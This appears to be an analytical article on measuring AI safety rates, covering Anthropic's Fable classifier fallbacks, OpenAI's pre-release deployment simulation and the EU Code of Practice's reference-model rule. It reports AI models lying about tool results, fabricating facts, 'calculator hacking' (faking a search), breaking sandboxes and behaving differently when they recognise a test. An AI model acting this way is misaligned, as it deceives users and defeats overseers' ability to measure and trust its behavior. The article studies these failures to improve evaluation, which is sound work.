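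A fallback rate for Fable 5 therefore needs to be reported with its date, classifier version, access path and fallback setting. The independent tests predate the July change, so their cybersecurity results describe a classifier that was in public use for only three days.

The mix of sessions can also change in response to the classifiers. Biologists who keep getting answers from Opus may start using Opus directly, which lowers Fable 5's fallback rate even though the classifiers haven't improved. If they return once the classifiers improve, the rate may fall by less than the developer's tests predicted.

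### What Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 changed

In September, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from the previous ones on Fable 5. The reduction comes from both a more precise classifier and a looser rule, which lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) still go to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

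The same September announcement repeats the 85% figure for biology but applies it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August it covered all biology-related fallbacks. If professional requests still triggered the classifier as often as before, the reduction across all biology requests must be smaller than the reduction for elementary ones. The two rounded figures can match only if professional requests were too rare to affect the rounding.

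Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across the website, Claude Code and Cowork (its tool for office work). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

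The 55% is a weighted average. If these two fields account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Biology's share of the blocks would then rise from a quarter to a third after the change. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a biology lab could see little of the improvement.

The newest system card again describes one AI model with two sets of safeguards, as thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

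Applying these reductions to the "under 5%" from June would not give Fable 5.2's session rate, because the June figure counts sessions with any fallback and the November figure counts blocks. If one session in 100 used to have 20 blocks and now has nine, blocks have fallen by 55%, but the share of sessions affected is still 1%.

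## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting the next release's failure rate

A developer usually learns how often a new AI model misbehaves in real use only after releasing it. OpenAI now tries to estimate this production rate before release by having the new model respond to real conversations that people had with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They work at OpenAI and used its private logs, so outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison.

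### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the AI model now in use. In each one, pick a user message and delete everything after it, including the old AI model's reply.
2. Have the new AI model, called the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an AI grader label the replies for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
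5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new AI model and compare the two rates.

If the candidate model writes something hateful in 25 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The rate needs no conversion because the prompts are a sample of ordinary use. Estimating the production rate from hard prompts, which developers choose because they show progress, would require an extra assumption.

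The forecast still describes a particular population, because the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

### Four releases and 60 forecasts

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehavior, of which eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm, and nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. It makes one forecast per category for each of the three later releases, or 60 forecasts.

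The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the results couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in two of the forecasts they were comparing with the simulation. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse in both comparisons, and the paper reports the corrected results.

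### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

One rival forecast is simply the previous release's production rate. It assumes that nothing will change.

The other comes from OpenAI's challenging prompts, the hard test set in its system cards. To turn a test result into a production rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

Each line has two unknowns, α and β, which are estimated from only three earlier releases. The test covers nine of the 20 categories.

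The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Challenging prompts | Simulation | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
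| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best result is for lying about tools. The rate of such lies more than tripled between releases, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all 60 forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates on a log scale (0.91), partly because rates differ so much between categories. A forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are far more common than extremism would also get a high correlation.

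A fairer test is whether the simulation beats the simpler forecasts. These are the errors for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates:

| Forecast | Categories | Median error | Within a factor of 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | all 20 | 1.5-fold | 13 | 5-fold |
| Simulation | all 20 | 1.5-fold | 15 | 21-fold |
| Previous rate | 9 with a hard test | 1.4-fold | 7 | 5-fold |
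| Simulation | 9 with a hard test | 1.5-fold | 8 | 4-fold |
| Challenging prompts | 9 with a hard test | 1.9-fold | 5 | over 30-fold |

The challenging prompts gave the least accurate forecasts, largely because GPT-5.4 had no failures on them in two categories. In one of these, non-violent wrongdoing, the lack of failures led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

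The simulation and the previous rate performed about equally well in the formal comparison, in which Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the actual counts. The simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its average score was better than that of the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not consider that result confirmatory because they corrected the challenging-prompt forecast after seeing the outcomes.

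### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

A developer may care more about whether a problem is getting worse than about its exact rate. To test this, the researchers compared the simulated rates for the old and new AI models and checked whether the rate in production changed in the same direction. The previous rate can't serve as a competing forecast here because it always implies no change.

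In categories covered by the challenging prompts, there were 13 cases over the three releases in which the production rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

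With only thirteen cases, the 95% interval around 92% runs from about 67% to 99%, even if the cases are independent. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every release had a perfect score and the test therefore forecast no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the challenging prompts were right in seven. The extremism misses are still informative, because a test that every release passes can't show that a rare problem is growing. The production rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

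In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly eight times and the challenging prompts did so nine times. Both results are close to chance, but predicting the wrong direction matters little when the change is small.

### When the previous rate is the better forecast

The researchers also split the GPT-5.4 forecasts by how much the production rate changed. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. They suggest that the simulation has some constant bias, which matters most when the real change is small.

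This split exaggerates how useful the simulation would have been. When the previous rate is used as the forecast, its error equals the size of the change, so choosing the categories with large changes means choosing those where that forecast was least accurate. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

A developer does know how far each simulated forecast is from the previous rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in four of them, and the previous rate was closer in the other four. So when the simulation predicted a large change, it was no more reliable than assuming no change.

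Part of the problem can be fixed by using both sources. GPT-5.2's actual harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6, so the simulation seems to run low on harassment. For GPT-5.4 it gave 36.5. Scaling up by the same proportion gives

36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6 = 54.4

which is much closer to the actual 63.4. Doing this for the nine categories with published figures lowers the median error from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. Four forecasts get better and four get worse, so nine categories are too few to show that the correction works in general.

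Using the previous release's rate was a reasonable way to guess GPT-5.4's, but conditions were unusually favorable. The same developer made both releases, and the researchers measured both in the same product with the same graders. Even so, the old rate was off by more than a factor of two in seven of 20 categories. Old rates don't show which categories will be that far off, and Claude Opus 4.6's results on RefusalBench similarly gave no sign of the jump in Opus 4.7.

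### Where the errors come from

**The simulated environment.** Two ingredients of a forecast can be wrong: the old conversations may differ from the new ones, and the simulation may differ from the real product. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations taken from GPT-5.2's users. The researchers separate the two errors by also having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own users:

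forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / actual rate]

The first bracket measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the artificial environment. These effects can cancel. If the old conversations double the rate and the artificial environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right, but only by luck.

Calculator hacking shows how large the second error can be. An AI model does this when it uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2.

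The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfectly simulated environment, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error here. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation used a different sampling system from production, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and tools are especially hard to simulate.

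Coding agents are harder still to simulate, since one task can involve hundreds of steps that read or change files. Letting an unreleased AI model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another AI model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. A third AI model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, the matching code and records of past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

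People may use a new release differently, especially if it can do things the old one couldn't. This change in use was a smaller source of error in this study, but the researchers warn that their results don't cover a sudden leap in what an AI model can do.

Rates also change while a release is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one release's lifetime than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came between releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a release. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 come from its second and third weeks in use, so they may not describe its third month. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts.

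The method also replaces only one reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model, so it does not capture how the new model would have changed the conversation before that point. Preliminary experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

**Graders.** The same graders label the simulated and the real replies, so comparing the two rates may not reveal the graders' mistakes. Suppose a misbehavior occurs in five of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The grader will flag 15 replies per 100,000, ten of them by mistake. The forecast may match the production figure even though both are three times the true rate. If a new release halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only from 15 to 12.5 per 100,000.

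According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. Graders for dishonesty also read the model's written reasoning, so if later releases reason less openly, the measured rate of dishonesty could fall without any improvement in behavior.

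OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

New kinds of misbehavior must be more common than that before the search can reliably find them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their search would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. They could be confident of getting ten cases only if the true rate was at least about 2.9 per 100,000, which would produce 20 cases on average. They found no new type. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new type they know of in these releases. In a retrospective test, the search would have caught it before release, but catching one fairly common behavior is weak evidence that the search would catch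 others.

### Can the AI model tell it is a test?

In Garg and colleagues' study, AI models refused more harmful prompts when told about the evaluation, so a test used to forecast ordinary behavior needs to be hard to recognize as a test.

OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether each conversation came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks, the figure was 98.9% or higher, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

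The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of test awareness. They found explicit mentions of an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of conventional alignment tests. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

This is strong evidence that the simulated chats look real, but a forecast can fail for other reasons, as calculator hacking shows. Tool errors may also reveal that a chat is simulated. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that errors and other surprises prompt AI models to mention being tested, both in real use and in simulations.

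### WildChat: a version for outsiders

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The people in these conversations had agreed to let them be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of the conversations.

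Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two AI models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide which model to buy.

Outsiders usually can't see an AI model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

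Unlike private logs, WildChat is public, so anyone can put the same conversations to AI models from several developers. No one knows whether the forecasts would be as accurate for other developers' models, since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's. The conversations are also old and contain little of the tool use that is now common.

For a new OpenAI release, the previous production rate might well be a better forecast than a rate based on WildChat. Outsiders can use the production rate only if OpenAI publishes it with the dates and the graders.

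### Forecasts in OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI has included simulated rates in its system cards since GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 card, it described them as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The simulated rates, like OpenAI's main safety tests, leave out the effect of filters.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which removes any bias that affects both equally. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall from the new model, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found only these two changes statistically significant, using a lenient test that did not correct for the number of categories.

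The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.5's own users, the median error was 1.2-fold. Because the users were the same, this tests how well the simulation reproduces the environment, but not how a change in users affects the forecast.

OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the published forecasts fairly with production. OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.5 card and 8.6 for Sol in the GPT-5.6 card, but much of that drop could come from the new measurement method.

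In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi welcomes the move towards production traffic. He argues that whether someone can trick an AI model into hateful statements matters little if such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable for hateful statements, but a sample of ordinary conversations is the wrong test for help with a biological weapon, where one success could matter more than the average.

### When EU rules let one AI model stand for another

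The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a legal test for carrying evidence forward. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced AI models.

Under the Code, a developer may claim that a new AI model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this claim separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

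The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own AI models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

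The new AI model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

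The developer must justify the claim in its report to the AI Office and allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. It can then skip independent outside evaluations for that risk before release, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the claim holds for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to update the report every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

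Parts of the Code fit the evidence on safety rates well. In such comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a claim about one version doesn't necessarily cover another with different safeguards. The Code also seems to prevent a gradual rise in failure rates across releases. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, so one that skipped parts of it probably doesn't qualify. If each release could instead be compared with the one before, five increases of 20% would make the rate about 2.5 times as high.

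The benchmark condition is weaker evidence about behavior. It requires equal or lower scores, which makes sense only if a high score means danger, so the benchmarks are presumably capability tests. The web edition in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* states this explicitly, though the official PDF doesn't. Testing capability is sound for some risks, since an AI model that can't design a pathogen can't help anyone do so, even if it never refuses a request. But capability scores don't show how often an AI model will deceive its users or ignore instructions, and loss of control depends on tendencies like these.

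Much therefore depends on the last condition, which covers only known differences and foreseeable increases. A developer that tests little will know of few differences. Increases are also hard to foresee, as the GPT-5 results show. Production rates changed by at least 1.5-fold in 11 of 20 categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and even a simulation with access to private logs badly mispredicted the rate of calculator hacking. Most of these categories are not among the Code's systemic risks, which are rarer and probably harder to forecast.

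The Code doesn't specify how wide the safety margin should be. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to use its simulation to show that GPT-5.4 would misbehave no more often than GPT-5.2, with a margin wide enough to cover 19 of the 20 forecast errors. A category would then pass only if its forecast rate, multiplied by about 3.6, was still below GPT-5.2's rate. This is stricter than the Code, which allows immaterial increases. Only two categories would have passed, the AI model's mentions of being tested and calculator hacking. Mentions of being tested did fall, from 10.3 to 2.2 per 100,000, but the rate of calculator hacking tripled.
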